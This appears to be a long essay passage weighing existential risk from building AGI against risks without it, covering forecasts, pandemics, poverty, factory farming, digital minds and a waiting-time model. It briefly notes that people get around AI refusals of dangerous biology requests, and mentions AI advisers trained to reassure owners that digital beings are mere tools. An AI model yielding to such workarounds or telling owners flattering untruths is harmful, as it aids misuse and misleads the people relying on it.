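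Governments have cooperated against dangerous technologies before. They phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and many ban human cloning. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody expected cloning to give them a military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer comparison, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining it.

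Conditions are poor for a lasting agreement. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* describes how multilateral institutions are weakening, leaving fewer constraints on countries acting alone. Individual governments may still restrict AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would keep one product off the market, which is much easier than stopping every laboratory in the world for decades.

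Enforcing a ban on AGI could raise or lower the background risk, depending on how willingly the great powers accepted the ban. Threats against a nuclear-armed country that kept building AGI could start a war, and a tyrant would find many uses for an agency that could inspect any computer. But a treaty that the United States and China both wanted might make the world safer in other ways, because inspectors who had learned to verify one agreement could help verify the next.

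### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, gives the best-known estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 experts spent months forecasting disasters and trying to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

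The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table combines figures that Hadshar reports with others from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
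|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no figure | no figure |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | no figure | no figure |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Other human-made dangers, including lasting tyranny and nanotechnology | 2% | no figure | no figure |
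| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | no figure | no figure |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

If the dangers are independent, Ord's figures for everything except AI combine to a risk of about 9% over the century. More than half of that comes from unforeseen dangers and the mixed category that includes tyranny and nanotechnology, while nuclear war and climate change together contribute only 0.2 percentage points. His non-AI estimate is thus mostly a judgement about technologies that don't exist yet. Without AGI, some of them might arrive much later or never.

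Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. That seems right, especially for the unforeseen dangers.

The superforecasters' figures for extinction from nuclear war, disease and natural hazards add up to about 0.09%, a hundredth of Ord's total for everything except AI. Part of the gap exists because Ord also counts permanent collapse and lasting tyranny, and his forecast period ends twenty years later. But his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs, and these differences can hardly explain all of that.

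Experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which perhaps leaves 3% for all other causes, although the two medians come from different groups.

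The forecasters gave these figures for the future they expected, in which AI might cause a pandemic or help to stop one, so none of them is strictly an estimate for a world without AGI.

### War, disease, climate and natural hazards

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the danger most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. In his 2024 update, Ord judged that the risk had risen since his book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026 with no further renewal possible. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also ended its support.

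Killing everyone with nuclear weapons would be much harder. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, which is one reason his figure is only 0.1%. Larger arsenals could change that. The tournament's nuclear experts were more worried, and put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%.

Disasters that fall far short of extinction are much more likely. In October 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, so we can infer little about humanity's survival from these forecasts, but any realistic baseline includes a substantial chance of such losses.

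Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's results on biology with the institute, reports that most teams used history to estimate a chance of around 0.3% a year of a disease that kills over 1% of humanity within five years. At that rate, the chance of such a disease by 2100 is 20–24%. Most forecasters gave a lower figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Covid supports some of this optimism, since several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. But Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing, and risky research on pathogens has continued much as before.

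Specialists and generalists disagree about the danger from engineered pathogens. The biology experts put the chance of extinction from all pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Only seven experts answered this question at the end of the tournament, and the organisers had recruited some of them through groups concerned with existential risk, so they don't represent their field. The experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Either the experts had some other route in mind, or one of the two groups hadn't reconciled its overall estimate with its more detailed ones.

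Climate change has become less likely to threaten humanity's survival, even though it is already doing damage. Ord explains that emissions are no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range makes very mild warming less likely too, but most of the existential risk came from extreme warming.

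Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the least worrying, because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction were 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1% it would be 14%, and at Ord's estimate of 0.01% it would be 82%. Only people whose ancestors survived can make this inference, which weakens it somewhat. It is also weaker for natural pandemics, because air travel can spread disease in ways prehistoric people never faced.

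### Forecasts from 2026

The most recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but asked what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical tasks.

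If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause, which leaves about 5% for other causes. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total risk of about 7%, again leaving about 5% for other causes. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract or divide exactly, but they suggest that experts consider other catastrophes about equally likely whether AI progress is rapid or slow.

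The slow scenario isn't quite a world without AGI, since it describes AI in 2030 and AGI might still arrive in 2050. It is also unclear how much longer the scenario will stay plausible. *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier survey of the same panel, in which the average expert gave slow progress by 2030 a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance.

The experts disagreed about whether it makes sense to separate AI from other dangers. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. If the first group is right, subtracting AI's share from the total risk doesn't show what people would face without AI.

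### Losing a tenth of humanity and losing everyone

The superforecasters' medians imply that, among catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 150 biological catastrophes and about one in six AI catastrophes. Most of the disasters in a world without AGI would therefore leave survivors, while AI accounts for a larger share of extinction risk than of catastrophic risk.

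Even a disaster that killed 90% of people would leave about 800 million, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. The survivors would also have books, tools and some knowledge of what was possible. Nobody knows how reliably they would rebuild, and a permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe. If they did rebuild, their descendants would eventually have to decide about AGI themselves. How reassuring the chance of recovery is depends, as before, on whether future generations count.

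All these probabilities deserve caution. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that there is little good evidence on how well anyone can forecast decades ahead, and that the available forecasts conflict. On the prediction site Metaculus, one question gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while another set implied a 4% or 12% chance, depending on the method, of losing more than 95% of the population. The essay's own estimates, which it calls poorly thought out, are about 5% for existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, plus 50% for AI.

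The wording of a question can change people's estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Wording probably affects specialists less, but it would be surprising if it didn't affect them at all.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups may have started with different assumptions. AI risk is just as disputed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90%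 of AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 70%.

The estimates differ more on how large the dangers are than on which ones matter. Ord and the superforecasters both put human-made dangers well above natural ones. But it is hard to rule out any background extinction risk between about 0.1% and several percent this century.

### Stagnation and a shrinking population

Even if a world without AGI avoided disaster, its economic growth could slow. Long-run growth depends on new ideas, which have so far come from people. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then start to fall, so there may be fewer people to produce new ideas.

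Suppose women everywhere had 1.5 children on average. Replacing a generation takes about 2.1, so each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. With thirty years between generations, the population would shrink by about 1.1% a year. If the number of researchers, *R*, shrank at the same rate, all future research would add up to *R* ÷ 0.011, or about 90 years of work at the starting level. Progress would slow towards a halt if nothing else changed.

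But only a small share of people do research today, and a richer, better-educated world could keep raising that share for a long time. Birth rates might recover. The population would also decline slowly, taking about two centuries to fall from ten billion to one billion, so societies would have time to respond.

The effect of a smaller population on progress depends heavily on which version of the baseline is assumed. If specialised AI keeps improving, each researcher can do more, so a smaller population need not slow progress. If AI is frozen, people can use today's systems but can't rely on better ones to replace missing researchers. A ban strict enough to last for centuries might have to restrict those tools as well.

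### Lasting tyranny

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 thought rapid AI progress would make authoritarian rule more likely. China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, and the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. But the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian too if AI progress is rapid. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

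A government doesn't need AGI to read its citizens' messages or recognise their faces, so a world with only narrow AI would still face some risk of lasting tyranny. But dictators have always needed soldiers who will shoot and officials who will obey, and they have all eventually died. AGI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and perhaps help a regime plan its own succession. A tyranny that lasts for thousands of years therefore seems less likely without AGI, though a global agency with unchecked power to enforce a ban on AGI would make it more likely again.

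### How grim or hopeful the baseline is

In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander made one of the bleakest forecasts for a world without AI. He thought there was an over 50% chance that within a century humanity would be dead or in severe decline, on the way to conditions like Venezuela's. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of extinction. If humanity survived, he expected economic stagnation, growing authoritarianism and falling birth rates to impoverish the world. He didn't conclude that companies should rush to build AI, and he was open to short, carefully designed pauses in its development.

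His figure combines very different outcomes, from a decline like Venezuela's, which is recoverable, to extinction. The biological part is also far higher than other estimates. Even if biology accounts for only half of his 50%, that is over seven times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics and about 25 times the tournament experts' figure for extinction from all pathogens.

Critics thought Alexander's evidence of decline was thin. Progress can slow without reversing. He also pointed to rising costs in services such as education and health care, but these tend to rise as a side effect of growth, because other industries are becoming more productive. The world has kept growing richer for two centuries despite wars and intolerant governments. That record doesn't guarantee another good century, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a collapse.

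Some longtermists argue that settling other planets, ending scarcity and defending against every natural hazard may be practically impossible without advanced AI. If humanity never develops it, people might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, much as they do now, until an asteroid or supervolcano kills them. On this view, humanity would lose almost as much of its potential as if it had died out this century, so a permanent ban on advanced AI would itself be a kind of existential catastrophe.

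The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are doubtful. Nobody has shown that people with good specialised software couldn't do these things, given thousands of years. Nature is probably not the main threat. At Ord's rate for natural hazards, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving another 100,000 years of them. The loss is also permanent only if every later generation keeps the ban. A generation that learned to build AGI safely could lift it, whereas extinction can't be undone. The argument is therefore stronger against abandoning AGI for ever than against waiting a century.

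The hopeful case starts from the low natural risk and the long improvement in human lives. Far fewer children die young and far fewer people live in extreme poverty than in 1990, and this happened without AGI. Further progress of this kind would give people time to understand AI better and to build institutions that could manage it. They could also put existing knowledge to use. Ord is enthusiastic about sequencing methods that could detect an unfamiliar pathogen early, and about cleaner indoor air, which would protect people with little effort on their part.

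A longer wait for AGI would give institutions time to improve, but the last few years suggest that many of them wouldn't use it. Covid gave governments good reason to prepare for the next pandemic, but Ord says there wasn't even the usual burst of panicked spending. Funding for nuclear arms control fell as the danger rose. During the wait, people would also go on dying of diseases and old age that AGI might have helped to cure.

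### Whether AI raises or lowers biological risk

The background risk has so far been treated as separate from AI, but AI is already changing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI entering biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making, and argues that danger comes from how these interact. *ASI existential risk* argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating other dangerous technologies, rather than a system escaping control.

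Biology is the most disputed case, because some people want AGI quickly so that it can protect humanity from engineered pandemics. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) rejects this reasoning. AI companies can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways around the refusals, and some competitor will probably be less careful. Even perfect refusals wouldn't solve the problem the essay considers fatal, which is that AI speeds up science in general, and researchers can't advance biology without also learning things that someone could misuse.

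According to the essay, nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but people probably will within a hundred years even without AI. If AI packs a century of progress into a decade, that knowledge could arrive by 2036. Governments would then have far less time to notice the danger and respond, even if, as the essay allows, 2036 with AI may be no more dangerous than 2126 without it.

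The essay also describes a conflict between reducing biological risk and reducing AI risk. AI would end the biological danger only once it could stop anyone from causing a pandemic, which, according to the essay, would mean controlling nearly everything. Reaching that stage quickly would shorten the period of biological danger but give safety researchers less time to make AI safe.

One reader objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. In computer security, a powerful AI system can find flaws for attackers, but defenders who get it slightly earlier can fix them first. Another reader thought companies and governments could steer AI towards detecting outbreaks and other defensive work, not just choose how fast to develop it. Readers also disputed the claim that control must be total, arguing that ordinary law enforcement already stops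 people from doing terrible things.

The comparison with computer security is limited because programmers can release a fix within hours, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and people may refuse it. A reader who criticised the essay's reasoning still thought that defence was less likely to win in biology than in computing, and that America was worse prepared for a pandemic than before Covid. The same reader doubted that the current danger is close to zero, since some states may already be able to do great harm.

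That reader also argued that, by the essay's reasoning, the world should have stopped the internet, which helped dangerous people find information and one another and may have multiplied the biological risk several times. Few people think it should have. The comparison shows that an increase in risk doesn't settle whether a technology is worth having. It doesn't refute the essay's narrower claim, though, because some people defend faster AI as a way to prevent pandemics, and nobody defended the internet that way.

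Much of the disagreement is about whether AI would speed up protection as much as danger. Suppose that at today's pace, someone could make a catastrophic pathogen in 100 years and full protection would arrive in 150, leaving people exposed for 50 years. If AI made both come ten times sooner, the exposure would last only five years, from year 10 to year 15. If it sped up only the danger, the exposure would last 140 years. With the danger arriving in year 10, AI would shorten the exposure only if protection arrived before year 60. At a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe while people are exposed, the total risk would be about 5% without AI, 0.5% if both sped up and 13% if only the danger did.

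The essay is therefore probably right that faster AI would bring the biological danger forward, but that doesn't show that it would increase the total danger over the century. Ventilation, vaccine factories and international inspections depend on construction and politics, which AI may speed up much less than research. Banning AGI wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because specialised systems can advance biology too. A freeze on all AI would slow that research, but by the essay's estimate people would still reach the dangerous knowledge within about a century, and they would have to build their defences without better AI.

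## Whether AGI would end or enlarge present moral catastrophes

People who weigh AI risk against poverty or factory farming usually assume that a career spent on one does nothing for the other. Some people concerned with AI safety argue that AGI will end poverty, disease and factory farming anyway, as long as it doesn't kill everyone first. If they are right, even a donor who cares only about malaria or chickens has a reason to fund AI safety.

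*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks anyone who believes they do to explain how AGI would solve the problems those causes address. After a solution is invented, someone still has to make it cheap and reliable, and people have to be willing and legally able to use it. An aligned AI, meaning one that does what people want, also won't necessarily end a practice that most people want to keep.

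### Poverty and disease

Without AGI, the long fall in extreme poverty may be over. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), one person in ten is extremely poor, the same share as in 2019. If economies keep growing at the pace of the 2010s, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025) uses growth forecasts instead and projects a slightly better outcome, with the number falling to 793 million in 2030 before rising. A version of its chart in RNA News' *The world has made huge progress in reducing extreme poverty* shows the number reaching about 932 million by 2040.

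Max Roser explains in the Our World in Data article that in 1990 most of the world's poorest people lived in countries that were about to grow very fast, such as China and Indonesia, but most now live in countries that have stagnated for a long time. Madagascar's average income is about what it was in 1950 and is below the poverty line, so everyone there would be extremely poor even if income were shared equally. Roser stresses that the projections only extend current trends, and that many countries have broken out of stagnation before.

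AGI could help such a country do the same. A village nurse could get a specialist's advice by phone, a farmer could identify a crop disease, and researchers might develop a malaria vaccine that protects people for life. But a lack of wealth or inventions is only part of the problem. Giving $3 a day to all 811 million extremely poor people would cost about $890 billion a year, less than 1% of world output, and existing tools could prevent most child deaths. AGI won't necessarily make rich countries more willing to pay for this, but it could make it much easier to afford. If world output grew tenfold, the same payments would take less than 0.1% of it, and rich countries might agree to that even if they cared little about the poor.

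AGI could also make poverty harder to escape. The World Bank reports that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. It estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half. If machines did most work more cheaply, poor workers could no longer escape poverty this way, and a poor country would have less to sell abroad. Its government might also have less reason to educate people whose labour nobody needed. The danger is more distant for the poorest people than for office workers in rich countries, because many of the poorest farm or run small household businesses, and AI may improve their harvests long before it competes with them.

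The hope that AGI will end malaria does little to weaken the case for fighting it now. A commenter on the essay about AI timelines notes that treated mosquito nets last only about three years, so a net bought today will do most of its good before AGI could plausibly end the disease. At the 2025 death rate, more than three million people would die of malaria during a five-year wait. The prospect of AGI matters more for projects that would take decades to produce benefits.

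### Factory farming

Child mortality has been falling for decades, but the number of farmed animals is still rising. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has predicted that the world will eat 40% more meat in 2050 than in 2020. If slaughter rose by the same proportion, people would kill roughly thirty billion more land animals a year than in 2020. The rise could be steeper if people switch from beef to chicken, because one cow yields more meat than a hundred chickens. Campaigners have got roughly 300 million hens out of cages in America and Europe over two decades, but at least three billion hens worldwide are still caged.

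The main hope for a technological solution is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) examines how much AI could help with each obstacle to cultivated meat over about five years, assuming AGI doesn't arrive in that time.

| Obstacle | Is AI helping already? | Could it help within five years? |
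|---|---|---|
| Developing cells and the liquid that feeds them | Partly | Yes |
| Making the process work in large tanks | Partly | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Partly | Partly |
| Cost of building plants | No | Probably not |
| Slow safety approval | Partly | Partly |
| Political bans | No | Probably not |
| Consumers' attitudes | No | Unclear |
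| Shortage of investment | No | Probably not |

AI is most useful for the science, and even there it needs data that companies keep secret. Building the plants is a huge task. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that growing 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. Costs are falling, and the company Vow built a 20,000-litre bioreactor for under $1 million. But Believer Meats, which had American approval and a plant that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly failing to pay its builders.

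The law is a bigger obstacle for anyone who expects AGI to solve the problem. Eight American states, with about 75 million people, have banned the sale of cultivated meat, as have Italy and Hungary. In the European Union, four countries that together have more than 35% of the population can block approval. Fourteen countries sent the EU's Council a note of concern about cultivated meat in 2024, and three of them, Italy, Austria and France, have about 30% of the population. AI could help campaigners fight bans, but the meat industry can use the same tools and has more money.

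Eating habits may be just as hard to change. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a forum post, argues that the robots, cheap equipment and better biology that would make cultivated meat affordable would also make animal meat cheaper. Someone rich enough not to notice whether a year's meat costs $10 or $10.25 will buy whichever kind they prefer, and the post reports that only 13% of consumers would now prefer cultivated meat. It gives an 80% chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat and, if it does, a 40% chance that meat made without living animals becomes the majority of production, for an overall chance of 32%. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had suggested 70% for the second step, which would raise the overall chance to 56%.

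These figures are guesses, as the post states, and the number of farmed animals might not fall even if most meat were cultivated. If people became rich enough to eat three times as much meat and 60% of it were cultivated, farmers would still raise 20% more animals than today. So ending poverty could enlarge factory farming. AI could also make the farms more profitable. In an August 2025 interview described in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farmed animals, warned that better technology might lead to "ever more intensive" farming. He also expected cultural and political resistance to continue after excellent substitutes were invented.

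There are good reasons to doubt this pessimism. Tastes can change, and in one experiment people rated an ordinary meat burger more highly when they thought it was cultivated. Producers may switch to cultivated meat before consumers demand it, because growing it requires no slaughterhouse and avoids the risk of bird flu. Greater wealth would also make it easier to pay for better treatment of animals, though farmers already neglect many improvements that cost very little.

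*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) gives a more than 20% chance that AI will provide a technical plan for cultivated meat within 15 years, and guesses that this would make work against factory farming two to ten times as cost-effective. It concludes that advocates should mostly save money and build up their organisations to prepare. Saving makes sense for spending that can wait, but a ban on cultivated meat that passes this year may be hard to repeal later. Moulange and McAuliffe put preventing further bans among their priorities for funders whether or not AI makes much difference.

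In March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating the motion "If AGI goes well for humans, it’ll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). A participant in the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), reported that a slight majority opposed it in the final vote, with one cluster of people who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and few who mostly agreed.

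The disagreement is partly about how strange the future will be. Matt Reardon argues that a civilisation able to settle space would have far better uses for matter and energy than raising animals. A commenter who talks to many AI safety researchers says most of them expect biological humans to become a small minority, rather like the Amish today, even if all goes well. Most people would then be digital and wouldn't eat, so factory farming might dwindle, and how society treated digital minds would matter far more.

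### Digital minds

A digital mind would be a computer system with experiences of its own. Nobody knows whether such a thing is possible or whether any existing system feels anything. Without AGI, the problem of digital suffering would probably be smaller, but it might not disappear, because a being can suffer without having general intelligence, as mice do.

AGI could make the suffering of digital minds an enormous problem because its owners could run vast numbers of copies. If a company ran a billion copies of a system that had a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be ten million, although in fact either all the copies could suffer or none could. AGI could reduce existing harms such as malaria and factory farming, but most of the harm to digital minds would come from building AGI.

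In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) considers a future in which people own digital beings and do what they like with them, as they do with software now. The beings might suffer, or they might just have much worse lives than they could have had. Shutting them down might count as killing them. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. But giving digital beings the vote could also be a mistake. If they multiplied faster than people, they would soon control the government, and anyone who thinks human life is distinctively valuable might regard that as a disaster.

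AGI might help prevent such mistakes by working out which systems can feel, and designers might learn to build AI workers that have no feelings or only pleasant ones. But the owners of these workers would have a strong motive to believe that designers had already succeeded. MacAskill suggests that people might even train their AI advisers, perhaps unintentionally, to reassure them that digital beings are mere tools.

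### When values become hard to change

A mistake about farm animals or digital minds would be much worse if nobody could correct it. Under value lock-in, the values that govern society become very hard to change, perhaps forever. Past reforms often depended on defenders of the old practice losing power, or dying and being replaced by people who had grown up with different ideas. AGI could keep rulers in power, carry out fixed instructions for centuries and prevent the upheavals that have given reformers their chance. MacAskill thinks greater control over the future and less disruption could both make early choices last.

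Lock-in could preserve good values too, such as a ban on torture. But people today disagree about which values are good, and most accept factory farming. An AGI that faithfully followed present human values could be safe for people but terrible for chickens. MacAskill suggests making some early commitments explicitly temporary, much like Williams's laws with expiry dates.

### Anthis's case for a wider moral circle

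In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the think tank Sentience Institute, tentatively argued that expanding humanity's moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people take seriously) should take priority over AI alignment as a way to improve the far future. Anthis's main reasons were that the far future may not be good on balance, in which case preventing extinction achieves less than people suppose, and that hardly anyone was working to widen the circle for the sake of the far future.

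Anthis estimated a roughly 5–30% chance that the moral circle would fail to include all sentient beings. Powerful beings might use weaker ones as workers, as experimental subjects or for entertainment. They might also find suffering useful, since punishment can motivate more strongly than reward. Anthis doubted that gains in efficiency would end all such uses, although they might well end the farming of biological animals.

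Another argument for changing society's values rather than preventing extinction is that it could make a larger difference. If the best future is worth +100, extinction 0 and the worst future −100, changing values could make a difference of 200, while preventing extinction could gain at most 100. Anthis gave this argument little weight because a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties, and conceded that technical alignment research was probably easier than changing attitudes.

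One reader replied that a wide moral circle is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI to go well. An AI that learned values carefully might avoid its designers' prejudices, and designers who cared deeply about animals could still make other terrible mistakes. The reader added that a petting zoo at DeepMind might influence the people who build AGI more than a campaign to abolish factory farms would. This is a good objection to treating ordinary animal advocacy as the best preparation for AGI, but it is weaker against the broader idea, because laws and public opinion may also constrain what AI companies do.

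Anthis's point about neglect has grown stronger. By the estimates in the 2018 essay, work on AI alignment and a group of leading farmed-animal charities each had budgets of around $7 million in 2016. By 2025, philanthropists were giving AI safety about twice as much as the surveyed farmed-animal groups received, and only part of the animal money was meant to affect the far future.

### How good the future would be if humanity survived

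MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the future is likely to be bad. He treats the future's expected value as *S* × *F*. Here *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* is how good the future would be in that case, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view. The future is then worth 8% of the best one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising *F* to 12.5% would achieve as much as removing the risk to survival.

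Whether improving the future matters more than ensuring survival depends on *F*. If *F* were also 80%, perfecting the future and guaranteeing survival would each add 16 points. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think *F* is low because a single serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent world, much as slavery and factory farming have spoiled real societies. They suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors. If there were ten factors and a society scored 80% on each, it would achieve about 11% of the possible value.

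But if *F* is 10%, then by MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, surviving into a typical future is no better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would think the gamble far worse. *F* comes out this low partly because a future confined to one solar system scores very low if filling a galaxy with happy people would be billions of times better. Someone with a person-affecting view won't count those missing people as a loss, and can worry about factory farming without accepting an *F* anywhere near that low.

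MacAskill considers improving the future roughly as important as surviving, rather than clearly more important, because nobody yet knows how to make lasting improvements to the distant future.

### Whether survival could be bad

A product of factors between zero and one can never be negative, so this model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. MacAskill says that his essays are mostly about making good futures better. The darker argument runs as follows:

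1. The harm people do to animals, and may do to digital minds, outweighs much or all of the good in human lives.
2. If humanity survives, this will continue.
3. If humanity dies out, it will stop.
4. The value of survival depends on whether the future contains more good than bad.

It would follow that survival is worth much less than most people think, or is even worse than extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept something close to the claim about present harm. They think the suffering in animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Whether it does depends on how much moral standing chickens have.

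The prediction that the harm will continue is much less certain, because factory farming is less than a century old and its growth is weak evidence about the next thousand years. But the risk doesn't have to be very high to matter. MacAskill's rough personal estimate is that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If a bad future would contain as much suffering as a good one contained happiness, survival would be worthwhile only if the chance of a good future were above 80% at the lower weight, or 91% at the higher. MacAskill expects missed opportunities for happiness to be more common than the creation of suffering, so he is more hopeful than this calculation suggests.

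Human extinction would not necessarily end the suffering either. Wild animals might outlive humanity, and an AI that caused the extinction might create digital workers of its own and treat them worse than people would have. Anthis also makes this point, so someone who fears vast suffering has reason to care about AI safety even if they place little value on human survival.

The last premise ignores people's rights. A child in Chad doesn't lose the right to live because people elsewhere run factory farms. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone can believe a gamble would turn out better on average and still think it very wrong to take it with other people's lives. Even a reader who accepts all four premises therefore has a stronger case for reforming humanity than for letting it die.

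Extinction would also remove any chance of reform. 80,000 Hours argues that even people who suspect the future will be bad may want civilisation to survive, because later generations will have more time to work out what to do. Anthis replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. Survival also keeps terrible options open, and it helps only if later generations are likely to choose well and able to act on their choice.

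Anthis is right that the reply depends on some optimism, though perhaps not much. Suppose extinction is worth 0, an unreformed future −10 and a reformed one +100. Survival is better than extinction if the chance of reform is above about 9%. If the unreformed future is worth −100, the chance has to be above 50%. Lock-in could push the chance of reform close to zero, so the reply is weakest if AGI arrives while most people still accept factory farming and AGI's builders make their own values permanent.

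## Comparing the risk of building AGI with the risk of not building it

AGI can relieve poverty, or entrench factory farming, only if its arrival doesn't kill everyone. People can lower that risk by waiting until researchers know more about making AGI safe, but they have to survive other dangers in the meantime. The two risks are hard to compare because the risk of waiting grows with time, while the risk of building AGI comes all at once.

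State risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. A family living under an unstable slope faces a small chance of a landslide every year, and the total chance grows the longer they stay. Transition risk comes from leaving that condition, such as the danger of travelling the only road away from the slope. If workers are repairing the road, waiting makes the journey safer but keeps the family under the slope for longer. For a civilisation without AGI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks. Launching AGI is a transition risk if a successful launch would protect people from most other dangers.

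### When to stop waiting

Let *h* be the yearly chance of a disaster that ends civilisation during the wait, and *P* the chance that AGI would end it if people launched AGI today. Suppose safety research lowers *P* by a fraction *s* of its current value each year. Another year of waiting then reduces AI risk by *s* × *P*. It also costs *h* × (1 − *P*), since a disaster during the wait destroys a good future only if AGI would have turned out well. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

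*P* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *s*)

Calculus gives the same answer. Suppose AI risk starts at *P*₀ and falls at a yearly rate *s*, while the other danger has a constant yearly rate *h*. If the launch comes after *t* years, the chance of getting through both dangers is e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*st*)). That chance is greatest if the launch comes when AI risk has fallen to *h* ÷ (*h* + *s*).

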